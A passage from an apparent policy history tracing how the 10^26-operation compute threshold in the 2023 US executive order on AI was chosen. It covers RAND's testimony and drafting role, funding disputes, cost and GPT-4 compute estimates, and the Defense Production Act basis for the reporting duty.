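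None of the four statements combines the law, the reporting duty and the number. In April, Matheny named the law and the reporting duty but used a different unit. In June, he gave the number and the duty but not the law. In September, Alstott gave the number but attached heavier duties to it. A drafter relying only on the testimony would have had to take the law from one statement and the number from another. Someone who followed RAND's work could have done that, but someone who had read none of it could have reached the same result by drawing on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

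Neither witness mentioned the order's most unusual details: a separate threshold for biological models, a minimum connection speed and a limit on a cluster's operations per second. The unsigned document included some of the ideas behind these details, namely that chips for training usually need to be close together with fast connections and that special data useful for designing biological weapons needed separate treatment, but it gave no figures for either.

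It is also unclear how closely members of Congress considered the number. According to the record of the September hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Alstott mentioned the 10,000 chips aloud but not 10^26. He told the senators only that the threshold could be "several times larger than any AI system made today". Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and perhaps less. He thought it unreasonable to expect senators to draft a bill themselves, and asked who should be in charge.

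Alstott answered that no part of government had clear authority to stop the release of an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people. He said Congress could give that power to an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department or the Department of Energy. His answer is consistent with RAND's earlier suggestion of the Defense Production Act, because requiring a company to provide information is a much smaller power than forbidding it to release a product. The order put the Commerce Department in charge of the reporting requirement, but this is weak evidence of Alstott's influence because he had named four options.

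By the time of that hearing, the White House had already settled on some kind of compute threshold. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*, published three days later, described an unfinished order that would make cloud companies disclose customers who bought computing resources "beyond a certain threshold". Alstott's testimony almost certainly came too late to suggest the idea. The White House's plans could even have influenced the testimony, since former White House officials might well have known what their old colleagues were planning. That is less likely for the April testimony, which contains the legal route and came more than five months before the Semafor report. Witnesses like Matheny and Alstott could also have advised the drafters privately, but people who were involved would have to confirm that.

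## Accounts of who drafted the US order

RAND helped the White House draft the executive order. Politico reported this in December 2023, and RAND's spokespeople have acknowledged that its staff contributed, but say they contributed less than Politico described. They also dispute whether RAND proposed the reporting requirements or only helped officials who already wanted them. The dispute has produced no explanation of why 10^26 was chosen.

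### RAND's contribution

Politico's Brendan Bordelon had a recording of an internal RAND meeting, held a few days before Biden signed the order, in which Matheny told staff that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Bordelon also reported that RAND's senior information scientist, evidently Alstott, and some colleagues had given officials "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated these points in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He called Matheny's remark an open admission, although Matheny had made it to his own employees.

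The remark is good evidence that RAND took part. Matheny had no obvious need to defend the work to his staff, although the head of a research organisation may be tempted to overstate its influence. The remark is weaker evidence about RAND's role in choosing the 10^26 figure. Section 4 also covers testing standards, biological security and AI-generated images, and the thresholds take up only a few lines, so RAND could have written substantial drafts for the section without working on them.

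DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarized Bordelon's story but went further, describing RAND as drafting "the final documents". This is probably a loose paraphrase, since White House lawyers and several departments would normally review a draft from outside the government before a president signed it.

RAND's spokesperson told Politico that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz took this as an attempt to play down RAND's role. An AI researcher whom Politico did not name was troubled that RAND had made the first recommendations. Liberty Nation, a partisan commentary site, quotes the researcher as objecting that RAND had been "the initial recommender for key provisions" when it could simply have helped with the administration's own priorities. The researcher thought RAND had gone from a "technical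 assistance operation" to an "influence operation".

If White House officials had already decided to require reporting above a compute threshold and only asked RAND to suggest a figure, RAND supplied the number but not the metric or the reporting requirement. If RAND brought the whole scheme to them, it may have supplied all three.

In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025), a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is consistent with the recording if Matheny was describing his colleagues' work. He is still part of the threshold's history because he proposed 10^26 to Congress in June 2023.

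A request from officials would not show that the idea was theirs either. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 interview, Matheny said that the sponsor who pays for a study decides the question and RAND decides the answer. But he said RAND often tells sponsors that they are asking the wrong question, and he estimated that it persuades them about a third of the time. He was speaking of RAND's work in general, and his description makes it hard to clearly separate assistance from influence.

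### Alstott's licensing proposal

Two months before the story about the order, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that on April 19, 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. Alstott wrote that he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and that it was "not a RAND report". He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the contents of the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the proposal was not final.

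Alstott's plan, as reported by Politico, was probably the unsigned proposal with the threshold of 10^27 bit operations, or another draft of it. Both concern licences. The proposal has a section on "AI Proliferation", and Politico quotes the plan as aiming to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. The proposal also shares a distinctive sentence with Alstott's September testimony. Politico did not report any thresholds from the plan, so the identification rests on these similarities.

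Also on April 19, Matheny gave the Senate Armed Services subcommittee the same three figures. If Alstott wrote the unsigned document, then RAND's president and one of its senior scientists were giving Congress the same figures at the same time, Matheny in public and Alstott in private. That would make it much less likely that Matheny took the figures from an outside group, which was possible while the document's author was unknown. It would also mean that Alstott had identified the section of the Defense Production Act on which the order mainly relied, six months before Biden signed it.

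Neither the email nor the testimony shows what RAND sent to the White House. But Politico reported that Alstott worked on section 4, and by then he had proposed 10^26 and, probably, the legal basis. This is the best-supported route by which the number could have reached the drafters. Officials could still have known the figure from *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which case a RAND draft containing it would have confirmed a choice they were already considering.

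### Senator Cruz's claim

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress, referring to Alstott's recommendations of September 19. The rest of his letter is openly partisan. He accused the Biden administration of using AI safety as a pretext for censorship, and he described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, though most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The claim about the recommendations is more useful because anyone can check it by comparing the two texts. Cruz cited them together in a footnote but did not compare them item by item.

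On large models and the chips that train them, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Alstott's proposal | The order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules start at 10^26 operations | Reporting starts above 10^26 operations | Same number |
| Companies report clusters of 10,000 AI chips | Companies report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | Same duty, different threshold |
| Developers of large models must keep them secure | Developers must tell the government how they protect them | Report only |
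| Independent assessors examine a model before release | Developers share the results of red-team tests | Report only |
| The government can hold back a model until its developer fixes the problems | No such power | Missing |

The order therefore omits the strongest power Alstott asked for and includes two of his other proposals only as a duty to provide information. If "captures" means only that the order deals with the same subjects, Cruz's claim is easier to defend but proves little. According to Pirate Wires, which cites the Brookings Institution, this was the longest executive order ever written. An order that long would touch on many people's recommendations, including those of people who had no contact with its drafters. In this loose sense, the order also captures Muehlhauser's recommendations on licensing, security and safety testing.

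The cluster thresholds are further apart than they look. At their 16-bit speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would perform

10,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^18 operations per second.

That is about a thirtieth of the order's threshold. Even 10,000 of the faster chips in Shavit's inspection example would reach only about 3 × 10^19, less than a third of the threshold. Whoever set the threshold used a different unit and a higher level than Alstott had given the Senate six weeks earlier. It may have been Alstott himself, in a private draft, or an official who wanted fewer companies to report. Either way, the drafters kept RAND's public number for training runs but not the one for clusters, so they were not simply copying the testimony.

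Cruz gave RAND until September 27, 2024, to explain in detail its role in drafting the order and to identify everyone there who had worked on it or advised the government about it. Full answers would be better evidence than his letter, which relies on Politico for its account of the drafting.

### What White House officials have said

President Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, put deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed in charge of developing the administration's AI strategy, according to the profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Reed was a veteran Democratic policymaker with no particular background in computing. In spring 2023 he met Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. RAND was therefore not the only outside organisation with access to the people shaping the policy, but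 there is no sign that Harris's group discussed training compute with Reed.

Elizabeth Kelly, then at the White House National Economic Council, has called herself one of the driving forces behind the order, in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies). Her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*, credits her with the order's domestic components, listing competition, privacy, and support for workers and consumers. Speaking to the Alliance for Innovative Regulation in 2024, while still at the White House, she described her job as covering financial regulation and the domestic and economic effects of technology. The reporting duty rested on a national defence law and concerned security, so other people were probably mainly responsible for it.

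Ben Buchanan is a likelier source. He became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, after working on technology at the National Security Council, and has since spoken about the order at length. In a December 2024 CSIS interview (*International AI Policy*, 2024), the host told him that another speaker thought the order and a later national security memorandum read like the work of different administrations. Buchanan replied that the same people had written them. He was defending the policy's consistency and did not name those people, but his answer suggests that he saw the order as the White House's own work. He also said the order took a "light touch" and contained only some national security material.

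A year later, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan defended the use of the Defense Production Act to obtain companies' safety test results. He argued that government should manage extreme risks, such as bioterrorism, that affect everyone but that no one else has a reason to deal with. He said the burden was very low, and that one chief executive had estimated that compliance took about one employee-day a year in total. His remarks explain the purpose of the reporting duty and why officials thought a light one was enough, but not why it began at 10^26 operations, a figure he did not mention in either interview.

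Buchanan's account better explains why the order used compute at all. He said he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as researchers established the scaling laws, that computing power was central to AI. In summer 2020, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. In 2021 he joined a small White House group that shared this conviction and included Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. The group worked for the next two years on controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

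These officials did not need to learn from RAND or *Frontier AI Regulation* that compute mattered. They may have needed help turning that belief into a rule about individual training runs, since the chip controls set thresholds for hardware. But the order's definition of a cluster combines a processing speed with a minimum connection speed, much as the 2022 chip controls did, which is a reason to suspect that somebody with experience of the controls worked on it. Buchanan's group had that experience, but so did officials at the Commerce Department, and Matheny and Alstott had worked in the White House before the controls came out.

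Buchanan did not say whether Khan or anyone else in the group worked on the order's thresholds. He did say he wished he could redo some of the technical figures chosen for the chip controls, and that he would have preferred the 2022 version to use a measure from the 2023 version. The officials nearest to the order evidently regarded such figures as first attempts, which fits the order's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to replace the thresholds and keep updating them.

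### The records of Buchanan's hiring

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported, from records the government released under the Freedom of Information Act, that Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House. Matheny, who held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, recruited Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

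The records show a close working connection between Matheny, the president of RAND, and Buchanan, who later became Biden's special adviser on AI. But they concern the hiring, which the newspaper links to the chip controls. Its article does not mention the 10^26 threshold, and Matheny had left the White House more than a year before the order. A former colleague's recommendation may well have carried weight with Buchanan, but the records contain no evidence that Matheny made one.

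Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He noted that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### The dispute over funding

Critics of the order's origins often point to Open Philanthropy, which funded RAND. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Politico's October story reported that Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and it funded the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks, including RAND.

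Critics argue that this money gave one view of AI, centred on catastrophic risk, an unfair advantage in Washington, and that the funder had a stake in the outcome. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies because few others could afford to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

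RAND answered that it has strict rules against funders influencing its conclusions. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies but not start-ups. He also said that Open Philanthropy had no active role in choosing or placing Horizon's fellows. However, Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it did not expect any particular worldview. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy, and the Washington Examiner reports that in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity.

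The newspaper also replies more generally that donors often support people who already agree with them. On this view, Open Philanthropy did not need to tell anyone at RAND or CSET what to think. Buchanan's 2020 article is consistent with this, since by his own account the scaling research had persuaded him. But his centre was already receiving the money by then, so it could still have influenced him. A grant can also matter without changing anyone's mind, if it pays for people with one view to be available when officials need help. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said that ideally government offices would have their own permanent experts. Both critics and supporters told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had too few staff who understood the technology.

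The argument went on after Trump revoked the order. In Fortune (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, called it top-down, and the writer Matthew Adelstein replied that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. His reply addresses whether the policy was justified but leaves open whether the money helped to produce it.

Funding may help explain why people who wanted to monitor large training runs were close to the drafters, but it is a poor explanation of the threshold itself. Open Philanthropy's policy specialist, Muehlhauser, had suggested a threshold in dollars that corresponded to about ten times as much compute. The critics mainly feared licensing, which the order did not introduce. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". In October 2023 Politico listed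 Horizon fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and in several congressional offices. It named none at the White House or the Commerce Department, the two places where officials were most likely to have settled the number.

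## What 10^26 operations meant in 2023

None of the accounts of the drafting explains why the reporting duty began at 10^26 operations. Comparing the number with the models, prices and computers of 2023 narrows the possible reasons, though it can't show what the drafters were thinking. The explanation would differ depending on whether every leading model already exceeded the threshold or the next generation was about to.

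### The distance from GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market when Biden signed the order. OpenAI had not published its training compute, so outsiders estimated it from reports about the hardware. On July 10, 2023, a few days after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described the model in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). According to a summary posted online as *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI ran about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at only 32 to 36 percent of their peak speed, partly because the system kept failing and had to restart from saved copies.

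Multiplying chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation, with the middle of each range, gives

25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

The summary gives GPT-4's training compute as 2.15 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 and labels the estimate low-precision. On that estimate, the US threshold was 4.8 times GPT-4's training compute. This fits Alstott's statement to the Senate in September 2023 that 10^26 was several times the compute of any earlier system.

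In December 2023, Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a House subcommittee that the threshold was "roughly two orders of magnitude" above GPT-4 (*White House Policy on AI*, Hammond 2023). That would put GPT-4 at about 10^24 operations, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate. Hammond supported the threshold and thought it would pick out the few companies trying to build human-level AI while leaving nearly all other research alone. If a well-informed witness could be wrong by a factor of twenty five weeks after the order, some of the officials who approved the number may also have thought it was much further above GPT-4 than it was.

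### How soon models would cross

If training compute doubles every T months, the time needed to grow from C₀ to 10^26 operations is

t = T × log₂(10^26 / C₀).

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, used a doubling time of seven months for the training compute of the largest models. At that rate, compute would grow from GPT-4's level to 10^26 operations in about 16 months. Counting from 2022, Scharre projected that a model would cross the threshold in early 2024.

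Other growth rates give similar answers. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimates that training compute grows four to five times a year, which makes t 12 to 14 months. That estimate dates from 2024, but the six-month doubling time Epoch published in 2022 gives about 13 months. Anyone drafting the order could have worked out that the next generation of models would probably reach the threshold. By contrast, with Hammond's estimate of GPT-4 and the seven-month doubling time, models would take nearly four years to reach it. He told the subcommittee only that it would probably take "a year or more".

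Models took longer to pass 10^26 operations than Scharre had projected. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The data cover only announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate, but they include no model above the threshold that was released while the order was in force. The reporting duty could still have mattered during that time, because it covered training that was under way or planned.

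### What 10^26 operations cost

Cost is the other obvious candidate for the origin of the number, since 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, another round figure. In a short article from March 2024, Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, went through the calculation for Nvidia's H100, then the company's newest chip:

1. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet has a figure twice as high, but it assumes that the chip can skip zeros, which generally doesn't help in training.
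2. At 40 percent efficiency, the chip does 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour.
3. Dividing 10^26 by that hourly figure gives 34.7 million chip-hours.
4. At $2 an hour, a price that assumes a bulk discount, the bill is $69 million.
5. Training runs go wrong, so Clark multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware problems, which brings the total to $104 million.

The same steps give about $10 million for 10^25.

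The estimate in *Frontier AI Regulation*, nearly $100 million or more, also covered only compute. Anderljung and colleagues based it on Epoch's cost estimate for GPT-4 and on a 2022 paper by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser at Georgetown's CSET.

Scharre estimated a cost of $155 million, with a range of $135 million to $170 million. His assumptions roughly reproduce that figure. He put the cost of a GPT-4-level training run at $50 million in 2022, and scaling that up 4.8 times gives about $240 million. He also assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 2.1 years, so 16 months of progress would cut the cost by about a third, to $154 million.

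According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4's original training run cost about $63 million at $1 an hour for each A100. The same training on 8,192 H100s would have taken 55 days and cost about $21 million. The last two rows of this table are estimates made by multiplying these figures by 4.65, the ratio of 10^26 to the summary's figure for GPT-4.

| Estimate | Chip and number format | Share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
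|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | H100, 8-bit | 40% | $2 | $69 million, or $104 million with allowance for problems |
| Clark | A100, 16-bit | 60% | $0.80 | $119 million, without allowance |
| Scharre | general price trend | – | – | $155 million |
| *GPT-4 Tokens*, scaled up | A100, 16-bit | 32–36% | $1 | about $290 million |
| *GPT-4 Tokens*, scaled up | H100 | – | about $2 | about $100 million |

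Most of the spread comes from the choice of chip and how much of its peak speed the developer achieves. The two A100 estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5 because Clark assumed 60 percent of peak speed and OpenAI reportedly achieved little more than half that rate, at a slightly higher price. The number format also affects the estimates. If Clark had assumed 16-bit training on the H100, the chip's speed would have halved and his first estimate would have doubled to $139 million.

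These estimates all cover a single training run. The *Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the rent for GPT-4's final run at about $60 million but the total cost of the model at $500 million. The difference was causing confusion in 2023. A reader commenting on the announcement of Epoch AI's data dashboard pointed out that the site put GPT-4's training run at $40 million, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said it cost more than $100 million. Someone who heard Altman's figure and read in *Frontier AI Regulation* that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million could easily have concluded that GPT-4 was already at the threshold. Epoch's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) warned that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

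Even so, every figure in the table is closer in ratio terms to $100 million than to $10 million or $1 billion. A drafter who wanted a power of ten that covered only training runs costing around $100 million would have chosen 10^26, and could have reached that number as easily from cost as from GPT-4. But nobody gave cost as the reason in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues came closest, when they suggested an exemption below 10^26 so as not to burden "small and academic developers". Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many companies, probably including the French developer Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. In practice a 10^26 threshold exempted small developers, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason.

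### The threshold for clusters

A cluster at the order's other main threshold, 10^20 operations per second, could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. At the share of peak speed that OpenAI reportedly achieved with GPT-4, this would take 34 days.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second equals about 100,000 H100s. That is ten times the number of chips in Alstott's testimony and a hundred times the number in Matheny's. The 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4 had a combined peak of 7.8 × 10^18 operations a second, about a thirteenth of the threshold. The threshold would therefore have affected very few computer owners.

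The two thresholds don't fit together well. To perform 10^26 operations in 95 days at GPT-4's utilisation, a company would need a peak speed of about 3.6 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 36,000 H100s. That is little more than a third of the cluster threshold, so a company could train a reportable model on a cluster that it did not have to report. This hardly mattered for American developers, because they had to report the model anyway. It would have mattered more for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Section 4.2(c) told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring the cloud companies to report foreign customers whose models met certain criteria. Until the department wrote its own criteria, a model would count only if it took more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the threshold. A customer who trained for three months on 36,000 chips would have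 met only the first condition. The drafters would probably have noticed this if they had worked through how the two numbers combined, so they may have chosen them separately or in a hurry.

There are at least two ways to arrive at 10^20. One is to divide the model threshold by a training time, here a million seconds, as Fist and colleagues had recommended in July 2023. The other is to round up from the largest clusters. GPT-4's cluster would round up only to 10^19, but 10,000 H100s already reach 10^19, and Nvidia was selling the new chips in very large numbers. A drafter thinking of the clusters companies were then building would have had to go up to 10^20. Nothing published favours either method.

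The definitions also leave the size of the cluster uncertain by a factor of two. The order counts any "mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" as a floating-point operation, with no minimum number of bits (Federal Register, 2023). An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the threshold refers to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" capacity, so the owner of 50,000 H100s might already have had to report. Read literally, "assignment" also covers storing a number in memory, which researchers leave out when they count training compute. American chip controls had dealt with number formats since 2022, and RAND's April testimony had avoided the problem by counting bit operations. The order's looser wording suggests that its drafters wanted a rough marker and expected the Commerce Department to settle the details later.

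### The lower threshold for biological models

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. The order gives no reason for this figure. Alstott's September testimony was largely about AI and biological weapons, and two of its six recommendations concerned companies that make custom genetic material. He did not suggest a compute figure for biological models.

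Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* collected data on nearly a hundred models and found one well above the 10^23-operation threshold for biological models, xTrimoPGLM-100B. This protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research finished training on June 30, 2023. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of protein data, so the formula 6 × P × D gives 6 × 10^23 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

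The drafters apparently set the general threshold above every existing model, but they can't have done the same for biological models unless they overlooked xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was only a few months old. Or they may have looked mainly at American models, which the reporting duty could reach. The largest American model trained mainly on biological data that the Epoch AI analysis mentions, Meta's ESM2-15B, was below 10^23 operations but within a factor of ten of it. Rounding the largest American model's training compute up to the next power of ten would have given 10^23 for biology and 10^26 for general models.

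Alternatively, they may have judged biological models more dangerous for a given amount of compute and deliberately set a stricter threshold. That is probably part of the explanation, because otherwise they would not have needed a second number. But this explains only why the threshold was lower, not why it was 10^23. Specialists had not agreed on a figure either. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article posted by the Center for Health Security, argues that regulation should begin with models trained on very large amounts of biological data and compute. Its example of a suitable threshold is 10^26, borrowed from the order's rule for general models. The article also recommends oversight at some lower, unspecified level of compute for models trained on especially sensitive data.

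The threshold for mainly biological models also left out general models trained on large amounts of biological data. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations learns from around ten trillion tokens, enough to include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences. Biological data would still be a minority of its training material, so its developer would have had nothing to report. The drafters did not work out a limit on how much a model could learn about proteins.

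### The first round number above existing models

For general models, there were fairly few powers of ten to choose from. This table uses Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, Scharre's growth rate and Clark's H100 prices, including his allowance for problems.

| Threshold | Compared with GPT-4 | When models would cross it | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about half | already crossed | about $10 million |
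| 10^26 | 4.8 times | early 2024 | about $100 million |
| 10^27 | 48 times | early 2026 | about $1 billion |

A threshold of 10^25 would have required reports on a model that millions of people were already using. With 10^27, the government might have waited more than two years for the first report. Only 10^26 left existing models alone and was likely to cover the next generation. An official who wanted that result did not need a precise estimate of GPT-4's training compute, because any figure between 10^25 and 10^26 leads to the same threshold. This makes the explanation plausible, and it also means that RAND, *Frontier AI Regulation* and White House officials could each have reached the number independently.

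Scharre writes that the administration chose 10^26 "because it was higher than current publicly known models", and that the threshold reflected a lack of information about such models, whose risks were "entirely unknown", rather than any known hazard. He was well placed to know what specialists thought, because Tim Fist, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, had written on compute thresholds for the same think tank, and Anderljung commented on a draft. But Scharre cites no official for the administration's reason, so his account, published five months after the order, is best read as an informed outsider's interpretation. It agrees with Alstott's description of the number in September 2023 and with the footnote in which Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking above every model trained so far.

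Later writers have mostly described the number in the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, places 10^26 above the most advanced models, 10^25 level with them and 10^24 below them. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls 10^26 "an arbitrary FLOPs threshold". That is fair if it means that nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^26 operations, but the order of magnitude is less arbitrary, because a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27 would have had quite different effects.

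No document published before the order derives 10^26 from a finding about risk. Doing so would have required evidence that models gain a dangerous ability once their training compute passes a certain amount, and in 2023 nobody had trained a model above 10^26 operations to test. Anderljung and colleagues made the weaker argument that more compute generally makes a model more broadly capable and so more likely to have dangerous abilities. This argument supports having a threshold, but it would support 10^25 or 10^27 equally well.

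If 10^26 marked a dangerous level of ability, the government would need to keep lowering it, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level, by half every 8.4 months in Scharre's estimate. But if it marked the frontier, the government would need to keep raising it as companies trained larger models. Scharre also saw a case for leaving the threshold alone, because future developers will be able to build much more capable models with the same 10^26 operations. The order required the government to keep the threshold up to date but did not specify whether to raise or lower it.

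## What the law and the agencies could administer

Even if the drafters chose 10^26 because it was the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, they still needed a rule that a government department could enforce with its existing powers. If this need explains the threshold, the reporting duty should go about as far as existing law allowed, compute should resemble the measures the Commerce Department already used, and the other measures available in 2023 should have been harder to apply. 10^26 should also have been easier to administer than 10^25 or 10^27. The evidence supports all of these predictions except the last.

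### A power to collect information

The order relied mainly on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 USC 4555), as Bullock and colleagues concluded. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, also considered section 705 the most relevant part of the Act when he argued against the order before a House subcommittee (*Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

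Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand information and reports from "any person", inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Before using these powers, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

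A compute threshold suits these conditions. It defines the scope of the inquiry in one line, and companies can tell whether they must report. If they couldn't, prosecutors would find it hard to prove a wilful failure to report. The government could also fairly argue that it lacked the data, since outsiders could only estimate how much compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

Section 705 does not let the government forbid anyone to train or sell a model. A licensing requirement would have needed a different legal basis, and the rest of the Act offers little. Title I lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. Bullock and colleagues considered whether the government could use this power to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met licensing requirements. They thought this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a power that no president had exercised since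 the Cold War. They concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

Officials who wanted to act without Congress therefore had a strong reason to settle for requiring reports. RAND had paired the same law with the same requirement in April 2023. Officials could also have wanted a light requirement first and then chosen a law to match. Buchanan's later description of the order as a "light touch" is consistent with both explanations.

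The order did not require companies to test their models. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, had written guidance on red-team testing, companies had to share the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself. Twenty state attorneys general read the order more broadly, as making companies conduct tests, in a letter that Chilson quotes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that the order did not require tests, but they expected it to push companies strongly towards testing, because a company with no results to share would look irresponsible.

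### Objections to using the Act

Opposition was strong by January 2024, when the reporting duty was about to take effect. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reports that industry lobbyists and Republican lawmakers attacked the use of emergency powers, which the administration defended as justified by the threat to national security. The same month, the campaign group Americans for Prosperity (2024) announced a legal complaint to obtain records of why the administration had chosen the Act. At the March hearing where Chilson testified, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called the use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", according to the U.S. House of Representatives record.

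Chilson also objected that the Act exists for emergencies and AI was not one. This is the weakest of his arguments, because section 705 doesn't require an emergency. Even *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), which also criticises the order, quotes language in the Act about meeting defence needs "during peacetime". The argument would have had more force against the rules on foreign cloud customers, which did require a declared emergency. For those rules, the drafters relied on the emergency that President Barack Obama declared in 2015 over malicious hacking. That probably explains why they described the models in that provision by their potential for hacking, while using the same 10^26 threshold.

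Chilson's better argument was that the Act is about production. Presidents have used it to give government contracts priority or to pay for new factories, whereas he expected this order to produce mainly "reams of filings". Section 705 allows the government to collect information it needs to administer the Act, so the reports had to serve one of the Act's purposes. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, since they wrote that the duty was meant to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra points out that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. In 2003 Congress also confirmed that the government may use section 705 to study what American industry can do for national defence. A list of the largest models and computing clusters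 could reasonably count as such a study.

The duty was unusual mainly because it had no end date. Bullock and colleagues note that the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. President George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on American business owners. Bullock and colleagues thought the order's use of the power raised real concerns about executive overreach, though they called the main public arguments against its legality "legally dubious".

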